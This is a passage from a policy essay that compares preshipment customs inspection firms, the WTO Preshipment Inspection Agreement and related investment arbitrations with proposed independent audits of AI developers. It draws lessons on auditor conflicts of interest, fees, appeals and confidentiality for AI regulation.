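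In customs, the conflict of interest should be worst when the inspector suspects over-invoicing, because that finding hurts the exporter, who is more likely than the importer to be a large customer of a Swiss or French testing company. A finding of undervaluation mainly hurts the importer. Neither the Pakistani nor the Oil-for-Food case was mainly about this kind of conflict, which is harder to document than a secret commission because a company can be lenient to a good customer without promising it in writing.

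The same companies now sell audits and certification for AI. SGS offers certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. In April 2026, Bureau Veritas launched an audit to help European businesses show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Bureau Veritas, 2026). The auditors review documents, visit the client's site and directly test its AI systems, which they assess under eight headings, including security, fairness and transparency.

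Bureau Veritas built the service with Amazon Web Services (AWS). An AWS tool automates the document review and testing, which cuts an audit from several weeks to a few days. The AWS team that made the tool also helps companies design and deploy AI systems, so Bureau Veritas may end up testing a system with a tool made by people who helped build that system. Bureau Veritas adapted the tool and uses its own auditors, who could still catch a problem the tool missed, but only if they did enough testing without it.

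Some researchers also want such firms to police the trade in AI chips. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes requiring importers of controlled American chips to hire a private auditor to check that nobody has diverted the chips. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau would accredit the auditors, and suggested candidates include SGS and Bureau Veritas. For every million chips, about 70 random site inspections a month would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price, compared with the 1% that customs inspectors usually charged.

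Counting servers in a data centre is closer to the inspectors' traditional work than judging an AI developer's safety plan, and another inspector can repeat the count. But the importer would hire the auditor, and an importer planning to smuggle chips would look for a careless one. Because the fee would be low, a large testing company might care more about the other services it could sell to a data-centre operator.

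### Impartiality rules for AI certifiers

ISO (2025) addresses some of these conflicts in ISO/IEC 42006, its standard for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier may not consult for its clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the work an "inspection" or "assessment". It may point out opportunities for improvement, but not recommend specific solutions. It may teach a public course if the material is generic.

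These rules would affect some ordinary commercial arrangements. Bureau Veritas advertises that its AI Act auditors will recommend ways to fix the problems they find. Such advice could help a client, but the rules would appear to bar Bureau Veritas from selling company-specific recommendations to a client that it also certified under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor who had recommended a safeguard would find it awkward to fail the client later for relying on it.

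Even with the ban on consulting, the client still pays the certifier and can switch to another, much as an importer could where customs let importers choose their inspector. The standard also covers only certification of management systems. A firm that tests whether a model can help make a weapon, or that audits a developer under Illinois's SB 315, doesn't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

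### Fees, repeat work and access to AI developers

SB 315 bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor can still bid low to win the first year's work. Suppose an audit costs $1.3 million to carry out, and the auditor charges $1 million because it expects to charge $1.6 million a year afterwards. If the developer drops the auditor after one critical report, the auditor loses $300,000. It needs at least one more year's work to break even, so it has the most to lose from criticizing the developer in the first year, when it also knows the developer least well.

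An AI evaluator that takes no fee from the developer can still depend on it for access. Customs inspectors rarely had this problem. Without a clean report, the exporter might not get paid and the importer might not get the goods, so both had reason to cooperate even with an inspection company they disliked. An AI evaluator working by agreement needs the developer to provide the model, computing power for testing, and staff who can explain the results. The developer can refuse the next request, or grant it too late for the evaluator to do the work properly.

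The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research. Developers often have good reasons for such limits, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has an incentive to accept them without much argument, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction is justified.

SB 315 improves on this by entitling the auditor to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. But a right to documents helps less when the auditor doesn't know which to request. Employees can point out a missing record or explain that a procedure works differently in practice, so the auditor also depends on their willingness to talk.

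Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher who told an outside evaluator about a gap in the developer's monitoring. The developer says the researcher disclosed confidential information, and the researcher says the evaluator needed to know.

Outsiders couldn't judge which account was right without seeing the messages and the developer's policies. A developer has to be able to stop employees from disclosing secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But such a dismissal could make other employees more cautious with evaluators even if the developer's account were correct, because few people will risk their jobs over an unclear rule. An auditor needs the developer to say in advance what employees may discuss, and a way to speak to employees without their managers present.

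### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Large inspection companies have a good answer to these threats to their independence. They depend on their reputations, and a firm with contracts worldwide would be foolish to risk them for one dishonest certificate. The same argument applies to AI auditors, since a certificate is useless if the firm issuing it certifies everyone.

The Pakistani case provides some support for this. SGS laid off the head of its government contracts division in September 1997, after the commissions came to light. Cotecna was in financial difficulty by 1998 after losing its contracts in Pakistan and Nigeria, though it may have lost them for other reasons.

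The UN gave Cotecna a new contract in the same year that a Swiss magistrate put its chief executive under formal investigation. The allegations had already appeared in the press, but the UN didn't take them into account. Pakistani customs went back to SGS some years later and accepted a free one-year service for checking suspicious invoices. According to Business Recorder, the service found gross undervaluation, false addresses or similar problems in 17 cases that customs had referred to it. SGS was evidently still useful, and a client that needs an inspector's expertise may overlook a lot.

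Reputation is likely to be a weaker restraint on AI auditors, because a developer that hires its own auditor may prefer one with a reputation for discretion and few surprises. Investors, insurers and the public would value a stricter auditor, but they would have to judge its work from a summary and a redacted report, and the developer decides whether to rehire it.

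## Exporters' complaints and the rules imposed on inspection companies

The PSI Agreement came mainly from the complaints of exporters, who had little reason to object to lenient inspectors. They said that inspection companies delayed their goods and rejected honest prices without explanation. In the 1980s, American exporters turned these complaints into a trade dispute. The resulting rules protect exporters from harsh inspections much better than they protect the public from lax ones.

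### The complaint of 1986

In 1982, a United Nations working party on trade procedures recommended discouraging inspection because of its costs and delays. The serious dispute began in September 1986, when four Florida trade groups filed a complaint under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974. That section lets the US government retaliate against countries whose unreasonable or discriminatory practices burden US trade.

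The complaint named Ecuador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Paraguay and Venezuela, which mostly used SGS. Rome lists the harms that the groups alleged:

- Inspection caused delays and extra costs, which they put at more than $150 million.
- The companies imposed arbitrary limits on prices.
- Exporters had to disclose business secrets without any guarantee of how the company would use them.
- A private company could in effect cancel a contract by refusing a clean report, and the exporter had nowhere to appeal.
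- Local producers and exporters in some poorer countries escaped inspection, which put American firms at a disadvantage.

The groups asked President Reagan to consider restricting imports from the five countries and ending duty-free treatment for their goods. The US Trade Representative offered a milder plan, including talks with the governments that used inspection, a search for an international solution and a study by the US International Trade Commission. The groups then withdrew the complaint.

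Exporters kept complaining. At a meeting in November 1986, some asked SGS why it couldn't review prices before they signed contracts, rather than when the goods were ready to ship. Robert Wareham, an SGS executive, replied that this would be price fixing. A manager at Paper Corp. of Cincinnati described a shipment that had waited four weeks, and said Bureau Veritas had told the company it could make no more than 5% profit on a shipment. Paper Corp. stopped selling to Venezuela.

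### What the Commission's survey found

The Commission surveyed 600 exporters and received 513 replies, of which 401 contained usable data. These firms had sold $1.6 billion of goods in 1986 to countries that required inspection, or 8.2% of American exports to those countries. Hamilton and colleagues found that about 70% of respondents strongly objected to inspection and 19% commented favourably. The rest had too little experience to say.

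Inspection delayed 40% of inspected shipments by an average of 20 days. (Rome gives 20 days as the maximum, but it is the average in the original source.) Shipments to countries that required inspection took 21 days to complete, compared with 7 elsewhere.

Inspection probably caused only a small part of that two-week difference. Many shipments to these countries were exempt from inspection, and exporters reported delays on 8.5% of all shipments. If each delayed shipment lost 20 days, the average delay across all shipments was 1.7 days. That average could be higher if exporters counted only unusually long waits as delays. Import licences and currency controls could explain much of the remaining difference.

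The Commission estimated that an exporter who had every reported problem would bear an extra cost of 2.8% of the shipment's value. Few shipments had every problem, so the expected cost was lower, at $527 or 1.3%. At these rates, the extra cost on the $2.9 billion of American goods that the companies inspected in 1986 would be about $38 million to $81 million. Even with another 1% for inspection fees, the total would be well below the $150 million in the Florida complaint.

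Inspection was most expensive, relative to shipment value, for small shipments. The cost per shipment was almost the same for Angola ($414) as for the Ivory Coast ($426), but it was 8% of the average inspected shipment's value for Angola and only 0.5% for the Ivory Coast. Hamilton and colleagues expected some small firms to stop selling to countries that required inspection.

Disputes over price were less common than the complaints suggested. For every 1,000 inspected shipments, the companies questioned about 35 prices as too high. In about 23 of these cases, the exporter supplied more documents and the company accepted the original price. In about seven, the exporter cut the price by an average of 10.5% to save the sale. Of the exporters whose prices were questioned, about 35% found out after loading the goods, when they presented their final documents, and another 29% found out after shipment.

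The survey can't show how many of the reduced prices had been honest. The inspection companies had some reason to challenge honest prices, because their contracts generally gave them an incentive to show savings and they regularly reported the total to their clients. They claimed $35 million in price reductions on American goods in 1986. The Commission's lower estimate of what inspection cost American exporters was slightly higher than that, but the savings figure leaves out any false invoices that inspection deterred.

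SGS dismissed the survey. Robert Burgess, president of its government programmes division, pointed out that the survey relied on exporters, many of whom would prefer importing countries to have no controls. He also said that delays for American shippers had virtually disappeared in 1987.

The first objection is fair about exporters' opinions, since a survey of taxpayers would also find strong objections to tax inspectors. It is less convincing about delays, because exporters also reported dates and costs, and SGS had its own records of when it inspected each shipment. The survey covered only 1986, so it can't test the claim about 1987.

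SGS had also asked the Commission for the names of the surveyed firms, saying it wanted to check that the sample was balanced, but the Commission refused. Some exporters suspected that SGS wanted the names so it could retaliate, which SGS denied. Justified or not, such a suspicion could make an exporter hesitate to complain about a company that would inspect its next shipment.

### From grievances to a treaty

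Governments discussed inspection in the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Indonesia, which used inspection companies, formally proposed the discussion because it feared that exporting countries would otherwise regulate the companies so heavily that inspection would stop working. The United States wanted to control the companies, reduce the obstacles to its exports and create a fast way to settle disputes. The negotiations ended in December 1993, and the WTO's *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection* took effect in January 1995.

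The Agreement binds governments instead of inspection companies. Nearly every duty requires the client government to "ensure" that its inspection company does something. If SGS misses a deadline in Houston while working for Ghana, Ghana has broken the rule. The exporter's government can then complain to the client government, but this arrangement relies on client governments to supervise their contractors, and many had hired a company because their own customs service was weak.

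The main duties closely follow the exporters' complaints.

| Exporters' complaint | What the client government must ensure |
|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | The company applies objective criteria equally to all exporters, and its inspectors work to a uniform standard |
| Unexplained decisions | Exporters can find out the procedures, the criteria for checking prices and their rights of appeal |
| Delay | The company inspects on the agreed date, then issues a clean report or detailed written reasons for refusing one within five working days |
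| Late objections to price | On request, the company checks the price before the physical inspection, and can't withdraw its acceptance if the goods match the documents |
| Loss of business secrets | The company keeps information confidential and doesn't ask for manufacturing secrets, production costs or profit levels |
| No appeal | The company appoints an official at each office to decide written grievances as soon as possible |

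The five days begin only when the company has finished inspecting and has the final documents, so an exporter who sends papers late can't blame the company for the delay. Rome explains that equal treatment allows a government to leave whole categories of goods uninspected if it chooses them by objective criteria, but the text doesn't make clear whether a government may exempt particular producers in the same way.

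The confidentiality rules addressed the risk of misuse more than known cases of it. Hamilton and colleagues found no clause in the inspection companies' contracts requiring them to keep exporters' information confidential. But according to Rome, exporters gave no concrete examples of misuse.

### How a company may compare prices

Article 2.20 lets a company reject a price only if it can show that it followed the Agreement's method. The company must compare the price with those of identical or similar goods exported from the same country at about the same time, under comparable conditions of sale. It must also give the exporter a chance to explain the price at any stage.

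Suppose an American manufacturer sells two pumps to Ghana for $10,000 each, and the inspection company finds that Kenya paid $8,500 for the same model. The company can't simply impose the lower price. If Kenya ordered 50 pumps, a quantity discount might explain the difference. Delivery terms, special features and the season can also justify different prices.

The company also may not rely on the pump's cost of production, the price of pumps made in Ghana or the price of pumps exported from another country. These limits prevent crude comparisons, but they also exclude useful evidence. If the pump cost $3,000 to make and German firms exported similar ones for $4,000, a price of $10,000 would look suspicious, but the company could not use either fact to justify rejecting it.

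The price rules mainly help exporters accused of charging too much. A footnote leaves customs valuation to a separate WTO agreement, so different rules apply when an inspection company thinks an invoice is too low for duty purposes. SGS's *Pre-shipment Inspection Internal Appeal Form* likewise allows appeals over price verification, but not over prices checked for customs valuation. By the late 1990s, most contracts included customs work and the companies were shifting their attention from high prices to low ones, so the most detailed part of the Agreement dealt with a declining part of the business.

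An importer who faces a higher duty bill has to dispute it with customs. According to the Commonwealth chapter, customs may use the inspection company's price to test the declared value but can't adopt it automatically, and the importer can produce evidence for the declared price.

### Few rules against leniency

An inspection company must give detailed written reasons for refusing a clean report and be able to defend its method when it rejects a price. It has neither duty when it issues the report or accepts the price. An inspector who is unsure about an invoice can therefore save time and avoid an appeal by approving it.

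Article 2.14 does address one cause of leniency, conflicts of interest. It requires companies to have procedures to avoid conflicts with related businesses whose goods they inspect, with other firms and with their own divisions that do other work. But the Agreement doesn't define adequate procedures or require companies to publish them. The article expressly excludes a company's relationship with its client government, the relationship involved in the alleged corruption in Pakistan.

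Article 2.22 may even help importers avoid inspection. It requires governments to set a minimum value below which companies won't inspect shipments except in exceptional circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover part shipments, but if an importer splits an order, the company still has to notice that the parcels belong together. The article also seems to forbid routine random inspection of small shipments abroad, though customs could still open parcels when they arrive.

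The Agreement doesn't require anyone to check a sample of clean reports or penalize a company for issuing false ones. This omission made sense because client governments already wanted to catch false invoices and could put penalties in their contracts, while exporters had no contract with the inspection company and needed outside rules to protect them. That reasoning fails when the client government is corrupt or doesn't check the company's work.

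Inspection may also fail when companies compete for the approval of the traders they inspect. Rome, citing a letter from an SGS vice president, warns that competition might lead inspection companies to accommodate importers or exporters at the expense of accuracy. SGS dominated the market and so had an interest in discouraging competition, but the warning was reasonable. No rule in the Agreement directly addresses this risk.

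### How the Independent Entity decides a dispute

If an exporter's appeal to the company fails, the exporter can go to the Independent Entity, the body set up under the Agreement to decide such disputes. WTO staff run it with the International Federation of Inspection Agencies, which represents the companies, and the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents exporters. Rome and the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, published by the US Commerce Department, describe the procedure:

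1. The exporter complains to the inspection company in writing. After two working days, either side may ask for an independent review.
2. The exporter applies within 90 days of the company's report or refusal, naming the provisions that the company allegedly broke. The application must include a deposit of 17,500 Swiss francs, or about $12,500. Inspection companies are supposed to keep a bank guarantee that covers the initial cost of one review.
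3. The Entity sends the application to the company, which can reply with its own evidence.
4. The Entity forms a panel from a list of experts. The inspection federation nominates one part of the list, the Chamber of Commerce another, and the Entity itself a group of independent trade experts. Each side proposes three names from its own part, and the Entity picks one of them. An independent expert chairs the panel, or decides the case alone if both sides agree.
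5. The panel decides by majority vote whether the parties followed the Agreement. It has eight working days from the request for review, unless both sides accept a delay.
6. The decision binds the exporter and the company. The panel divides the costs according to the merits of the case, and the Entity refunds any unused part of the deposit.

Experts nominated by one side must still judge the dispute independently. Rome quotes a source that calls the procedure "unprecedented" in the world trading system because both parties to the dispute are private.

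### Two cases by 2012

The Independent Entity has settled two disputes, according to the WTO Analytical Index's *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection* (2012). The WTO's *Minutes of the Meeting of 18 October 2005* (2005) record the chairman of the customs valuation committee announcing that the Entity had received its first case and was reviewing it. The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters is therefore out of date in stating that nobody has ever brought a complaint to the Entity. The WTO's count is more reliable because the WTO helps to run the Entity.

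Exporters gave the Commerce Department several reasons for not complaining. They feared retaliation by the inspection company or the country that used it. They also thought the procedure cost too much, and had no assurance that a decision about one shipment would bind the company when it inspected the next.

The cost alone would deter most exporters. In the 1987 survey, the average inspected shipment was worth about $40,000 and the average forced price cut was 10.5%, so the typical cut was little more than $4,000. At that rate, a shipment would have to be worth about $119,000 for the disputed sum to equal the deposit. An exporter who won might recover the deposit but not the lost revenue, because the Agreement has no rule on compensation.

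Some exporters may have had less to complain about. Inspection companies had usually accepted the exporter's price eventually, even before the Agreement, and the threat of a review might have made the companies settle more quickly. Governments were also relaxing the currency controls that had caused most disputes over high prices. In 1998, Rome thought the new procedures had won exporters' trust. But the exporters' explanations suggest that at least some had grievances and kept quiet, so the low number of cases is poor evidence that inspection was fair.

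WTO members also showed little interest in finding out how well the rules worked. The Agreement calls for a review every three years after the first. The first review ended in 1999, and by October 2005 the second was overdue. The chairman had invited members to submit ideas and received none.

In April 2026, the committee returned to the subject in an informal session where private-sector speakers described problems with inspection, and Cambodia and Pakistan presented their arrangements. On 8 June, several members asked for follow-up work on modernizing the Independent Entity and updating the official notifications about inspection, according to Freight News' *WTO members review preshipment inspection challenges and customs valuation notifications* (2026). They left these suggestions for informal talks with the next chair. Another proposal was to hear from inspection companies and businesses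 about current practice. These two groups already nominate the Entity's experts, while the treasuries that lose money to false invoices might have different complaints.

The Entity now has less to do, because a later WTO agreement bars governments from requiring inspection for customs valuation or tariff classification. Governments can still require checks of quality and quantity.

### National rules and company promises

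Exporting countries can also regulate inspectors working on their territory. In the 1980s, West German and Swiss law already restricted inspection companies' access to confidential information, particularly about prices. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs goes further in its *Regulations on the Management and Supervision of Preshipment Inspections* (1999, last amended in 2023), which cover most of the same subjects as the PSI Agreement.

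An inspection company must give Taiwan's trade agency a copy of its contract with the foreign government 30 days before it starts work, and report any later changes. Officials can therefore see what the company has promised its client, which exporters normally can't see. The company must also submit its procedures for protecting secrets.

Taiwan also offers mediation. If an exporter and an inspection company can't settle a complaint within two days, the exporter has 14 days to apply. If the company agrees to take part, the trade agency chooses three people from a list nominated by traders, inspection companies and the agency. They have seven days to suggest a solution, which can be extended once by up to seven more. Either side can reject their suggestion. The regulations don't require a deposit, so mediation may be easier to use than the Independent Entity, but a company that expects to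 lose can refuse to take part.

In guidelines for exporters published in 1996, SGS made its own promises to avoid delays and conflicts of interest, protect confidential information and offer appeals. It told Rome that it had worked within the PSI Agreement's limits well before the Agreement took effect. SGS's appeal form lists the relevant provisions by number, which makes it easier to turn a complaint to the company into an application for independent review. But these promises mostly repeat the Agreement and leave the same gap, since the form lets an exporter challenge a refusal but gives nobody else a way to challenge a clean report.

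### What can anyone do about a wrong AI audit?

A developer audited under Illinois's SB 315 needs an appeal less than an exporter did. An inspection company chosen by a foreign government could stop an exporter from getting paid. A developer hires its own auditor and can dispute the findings with it directly. If the attorney general sued over the findings, the developer could defend itself in court.

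Members of the public can do much less about an audit that is too lenient. An outside researcher who doubts a clean report can see only the summary and the redacted copy that the developer publishes. An employee might know that the auditor missed something, but can't make the auditor reconsider. Both could alert the attorney general, but they couldn't sue under the Act.

Appeals would matter more under the federal FRONTIER Act, because the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after a licensed verifier reported an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier mistakenly reports such a risk in a model that earns its developer $10 million a day. A 30-day suspension would cost the developer $300 million. An appeals panel that decided within eight working days, as the Independent Entity is supposed to, would cut the loss to around $100 million.

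Eight working days might be enough to find out whether the verifier tested the wrong version of the model or misread a result. Judging whether the model could help someone cause a disaster might take much longer, since another team would have to repeat the tests. The suspension should stay in force during that time, because the harm from releasing a dangerous model could be far greater than the developer's lost revenue.

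The bill allows the government to order a second assessment, which could correct a harsh or lenient finding. The Independent Entity, by contrast, hears only from exporters and inspection companies, and neither would normally challenge a lenient finding.

### Published criteria and protected secrets

Developers can reasonably ask to know the criteria before an audit. An auditor that chooses its criteria after seeing the results could fail a careful developer or relax them for a favoured one. Publishing the criteria also lets outsiders compare audits by different firms.

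But too much detail would help cheats. Suppose an importer knows that an inspection company will accept any price between $90,000 and $110,000 for a machine that really costs $105,000. The importer can declare $90,000 and save $3,000 in duty at a 20% tariff, with little risk. The PSI Agreement avoids this problem by requiring the company to disclose its criteria and procedures but not its price data. An AI auditor could similarly publish the dangers it tests for and the result that counts as a failure, but keep the test questions secret so the developer can't train the model on them.

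The Agreement's rules on secrets are harder to apply to AI auditing. Inspectors may not ask for manufacturing data about undisclosed processes, and they can usually do their job without it because they are checking a finished product. But an AI auditor often has to examine undisclosed processes. For example, to judge whether a developer can detect misconduct by its AI agents, the auditor needs to know where the monitoring fails, and the developer has good reason to keep that from the public.

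A duty to keep secrets confidential would work better than a ban on asking for them. The PSI Agreement also has such a duty, but it lets the inspection company share confidential information with the government that hired it, to the extent normally required for customs, payment, import licensing or currency control. Officials who needed an exporter's secrets could therefore see them, whereas SB 315 lets the developer redact its secrets before the state sees the report.

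### Rules written to suit the developer

AI developers will probably ask for much of what the exporters wanted, such as deadlines, known criteria, confidentiality and a right of appeal. These rules are mostly good, because inspection did delay honest shipments and auditors can also be slow or wrong. Requiring auditors to give reasons for their decisions might even discourage leniency, if someone independent could read those reasons.

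But such rules do little to prevent leniency if they add work only when the auditor reports a problem. Suppose a clean finding needs one paragraph, while a critical one needs 40 pages of evidence and leads to a month of appeals. An auditor on a fixed fee would lose money each time it criticized its client. SB 315 is better than the PSI Agreement on this point because it requires the auditor to explain its methods and assess the developer's controls whatever it concludes. A regulator could go further and require as much evidence for passing a safeguard as for failing it.

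The PSI Agreement could also rely on client governments to catch lenient inspections, because most of them wanted to collect their duty. Under SB 315, the client is the developer. If Illinois copied the Agreement, it would add protections for developers, who already control the contract, and give no one else a way to challenge a clean audit.

Panels modelled on the Independent Entity's would have the same weakness in AI auditing. A developer and its auditor may both want a clean report to stand, so a panel nominated by their two industries couldn't be trusted to judge it. The state would need to nominate some of the experts, and employees or outside researchers would need the right to request a review. The panel could examine the full report in confidence and publish only its conclusion. Some complaints would be groundless or come from people working for a rival, so the panel should be able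 to dismiss weak ones quickly, but it should not require a $12,500 deposit from an employee who has nothing to gain from winning.

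## Unpaid fees, cancelled contracts and the return of the work to customs

Inspection companies' disputes with exporters were usually over a few thousand dollars, but their disputes with the governments that hired them involved tens of millions. Between 2001 and 2007, SGS and Bureau Veritas brought four international claims against Pakistan, the Philippines and Paraguay, mainly because the governments had cancelled contracts or stopped paying for inspections. Other governments decided that customs should do the work again, whether or not customs was ready.

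### Four claims against client governments

The contracts sent disputes to the client government's courts or to an arbitrator in its capital. A company that distrusted these could try an investment treaty instead. Swiss and Dutch treaties let companies from those countries take a foreign government to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body at the World Bank. ICSID tribunals could hear complaints that a state had broken the treaty, for instance by seizing an investor's property, but it was less clear whether failing to pay a bill broke the treaty.

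The companies relied on a treaty provision called an "umbrella clause", in which each state promises to keep its commitments to the other state's investors. If that promise covers contracts, a government that fails to pay an invoice breaches the treaty as well as the contract.

The SGS contract at the centre of the bribery allegations was meant to run for five years from January 1995, but Pakistan ended it in March 1997. ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* in SGS's case against Pakistan lists the company's claims for $8.4 million in unpaid invoices for work it had done, $31.5 million in lost profits, $2.4 million for closing its operation and $70 million in lost opportunities. SGS also sought compensation for damage to its reputation, which it had valued at $213 million in a counterclaim in Pakistan.

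In August 2003, the tribunal decided that an ordinary breach of contract did not break the treaty. In the treaty's umbrella clause, Pakistan had promised to "constantly guarantee the observance of the commitments it has entered into" with respect to Swiss investments. No ICSID tribunal had ruled on such a clause before, according to IISD's *SGS v. Pakistan* (2011), a research institute's summary. The tribunal feared that a broad reading would turn countless contracts and administrative promises into treaty obligations, and would let an investor escape a court or arbitrator it had agreed to while the state remained bound. It wanted clear evidence that both countries had intended such a reading, and found none.

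SGS could still argue that Pakistan had treated it unfairly or expropriated its investment. But the two sides settled, and the tribunal closed the case in May 2004, according to italaw's *SGS Société Générale de Surveillance S.A. v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan*.

The Philippine claim was simpler and mostly for work SGS had finished. According to ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* in the Philippine case, SGS charged about $680 million for inspections between March 1992 and March 2000, and the government paid about $540 million. The payment problems began in 1998 with a change of administration. In 2001, a joint team from SGS and customs agreed that 192 million Swiss francs was payable, and the finance secretary saw no reason to reject the finding. The government then paid one million pesos, just under $20,000, as a token of good faith. SGS claimed 202 million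 francs, or about $140 million, plus interest.

The Philippines replied that SGS had no investment in the country because it inspected goods abroad. SGS had made this argument easier by agreeing to a contract that treated its income as earned abroad, and therefore free of Philippine tax, and by telling local courts that it was not present in the country. The tribunal still found an investment because SGS ran a substantial office in Manila and delivered its certificates to customs there.

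The tribunal also disagreed with the Pakistani decision. The Philippine treaty was more plainly worded, requiring each state to "observe any obligation it has assumed with regard to specific investments", and the tribunal held that this included paying a contractor. But the contract gave Philippine courts exclusive authority over contractual disputes. SGS therefore had to establish how much the government owed, in those courts or by agreement, before the tribunal would decide whether non-payment broke the treaty.

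SGS offered to negotiate but reserved the right to return to the tribunal, according to The Philippine Star's *SGS vows to act vs RP if case is delayed* (2004). Four years later, the government agreed to pay 150 million francs in two instalments (The Philippine Star's *RP agrees to pay SGS P6.2B as settlement* (2008)). That was about three-quarters of the principal SGS had claimed. The government paid the second instalment in 2009, nine years after the inspections ended (The Philippine Star's *RP settles P3.2-billion obligations to SGS* (2009)).

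Paraguay signed matching three-year contracts with SGS and BIVAC, a Bureau Veritas subsidiary, in 1996. According to ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* (2009), BIVAC said it had carried out about 70,000 inspections and that Paraguay had not paid 19 of its 35 invoices. The debt was about $22 million, or $36.1 million with interest by 2007. BIVAC also said that a two-year government audit had upheld the contract and that finance ministers had twice acknowledged the debt but had not paid it.

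Paraguay objected that a service contract was not an investment and that the dispute belonged in the courts of Asunción. The tribunal largely followed the Philippine decision. It found that the umbrella clause covered the debt, but that the contract required BIVAC to go to the local courts first. The case ended in August 2014. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists the claim as $36.1 million and beside it lists $21 million, which is probably the amount of a settlement.

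SGS did better against Paraguay. The government had paid only 10 of the company's 35 invoices and owed $39 million before interest, according to ICSID's *Award* (2012). The umbrella clause closely resembled the Pakistani one, and the contract again named local courts, here those of Asunción, but this tribunal decided the claim itself. It found in February 2012 that Paraguay had broken the clause, and Paraguay failed to have the award annulled. Wolters Kluwer's *The high-water mark of an umbrella clause* treats the case as showing how readily an investor can now bring a contract claim under a treaty.

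SGS (2014) announced in August that it had received $41 million, little more than its unpaid bills. Simple interest at 5% over 15 years would have added about $29 million to the original debt.

| | Unpaid fees | Total claim | Did the treaty cover the contract? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGS v. Pakistan | $8.4m | $112m, plus damage to reputation | No | Settled; case closed in 2004 |
| SGS v. Philippines | About $140m | The fees plus interest | Yes, but local courts had to settle the amount | 150m Swiss francs, paid by 2009 |
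| BIVAC v. Paraguay | $22m | $36.1m | Yes, but local courts came first | Case closed in 2014, probably for $21m |
| SGS v. Paraguay | $39m | $61.5m | Yes | $41m, paid in 2014 |

ICSID tribunals don't have to follow one another's decisions, so a company signing a contract could not know whether a treaty would protect its fees. The treaties gave the companies some leverage, but mostly after the work was over.

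### Working without pay

In principle, an inspection company could have put pressure on its client government by stopping work. Importers who needed certificates would have had goods stuck abroad and would have complained to the government. But stopping work would also have put the company's contract at risk and given the government an excuse not to pay.

SGS kept working. In the Philippines, it did so for 19 months, billing nearly 11 million francs a month. The contract required the government to maintain a letter of credit to pay SGS's invoices, but only for 7.5 million francs, about three weeks' fees at that rate.

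Paraguay's Congress put no money for SGS's invoices in the 1997 budget. SGS's country manager later testified that the finance minister had called this an oversight. The company accepted a repayment plan and cut its minimum fee from $280 to $200 per inspection. It also reduced its charge for oil products from 1.3% to 0.8% of their value, backdated to January. By July 1998, the ministry acknowledged a debt of about $24 million. SGS continued until the contract ended in June 1999, and the debt kept growing.

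A large unpaid bill gives the client leverage over the inspector. If a minister had asked SGS to be lenient with a friend's shipment, refusing could have put at risk the $24 million it was owed as well as its next contract. There is no evidence that this happened in either country, but SGS did make concessions on price while it waited to be paid.

Disputes over payment also came to involve the quality of the work. After SGS began its case, the Philippines alleged fraud and overcharging in the company's inspections in China. SGS denied the allegations. The tribunal said it didn't need to examine them at that stage, and the two sides later settled. A client that has stopped paying has a reason to find fault with its inspector, but its complaint may still be true.

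A large AI developer is unlikely to run out of money to pay its auditor, but it could delay the last payment while disputing a draft report. Even under SB 315's ban on result-dependent fees, a developer could say it was withholding payment because the work was poor. An auditor that had collected its whole fee before showing anyone the draft would be harder to pressure.

If a state hired the auditors instead, Paraguay's experience would be more relevant. A legislature could cut the audit budget after a report that embarrassed an important local company, or forget to renew it. Charging developers and keeping the money in a fund reserved for audits would reduce that risk.

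### Indonesia's exit in 1997

Indonesia returned import inspection to its customs department on 1 April 1997, after twelve years. Since 1991, SGS had worked as a subcontractor to a state-owned company, PT Surveyor Indonesia. The head of customs said the change would be good for national prestige and save almost $100 million a year in fees. Importers would send their data by computer, which was supposed to prevent congestion. He expected some corruption, but thought that training, better staff and the removal of officers with "the old habit" would reduce it considerably.

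According to Rome, importers feared that underpaid customs officers would go back to taking bribes, and a 1996 study had just ranked Indonesia the tenth most corrupt of 54 countries. Business groups asked for a transition of at least three to six months. The chairman of the importers' association wanted traders to be able to choose between the two systems until 2003, and to pay for preshipment inspection if they chose it. Some importers of textiles, footwear, plastic and steel stockpiled six months of supplies.

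Under the new system, importers calculated their own duty. Customs let a "green light" group through with only random inspections. It physically examined the goods of a "red light" group but did not verify their prices then. Officers had two years after the goods arrived to audit the declaration. Indonesia was therefore relying on customs to catch false prices later, when the goods might already have been sold.

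In the first weeks, clearance took five to seven days, up from one to three. The main container yard went from 60% of capacity to 90%. A month after the change, only 5% of importers were sending their data electronically, and 65% still used paper.

By June, importers were also complaining about customs and port officials who ordered containers into private storage without the owner's consent, at about $205 a day. They suspected the officials of working with the storage companies. Rome gives no proof of this. Some of the delay had innocent causes, such as unfamiliar software and an unusually high volume of imports, and ten weeks was too short to judge the system fairly.

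It is much harder to tell what happened to revenue. The Asian financial crisis began in July 1997, and Indonesia's currency and imports soon collapsed, so a fall in duty would be weak evidence about how well customs performed. Rome raises the possibility that ending inspection contributed to the crisis, but this is unlikely, because the crisis started in Thailand and spread mainly through currencies and foreign debt. We also can't assume that inspection had been protecting Indonesia's revenue, since Anson and colleagues found, on weak evidence, that it had increased underinvoicing there.

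The Philippines planned its exit much further ahead. When it extended SGS's contract in December 1994, it added an "Exit Program". By March 1998, customs was supposed to be able to value imports, pick out risky shipments, examine them as carefully as SGS did and maintain its own data. The government then extended the contract twice more, and inspection ended in March 2000, two years late.

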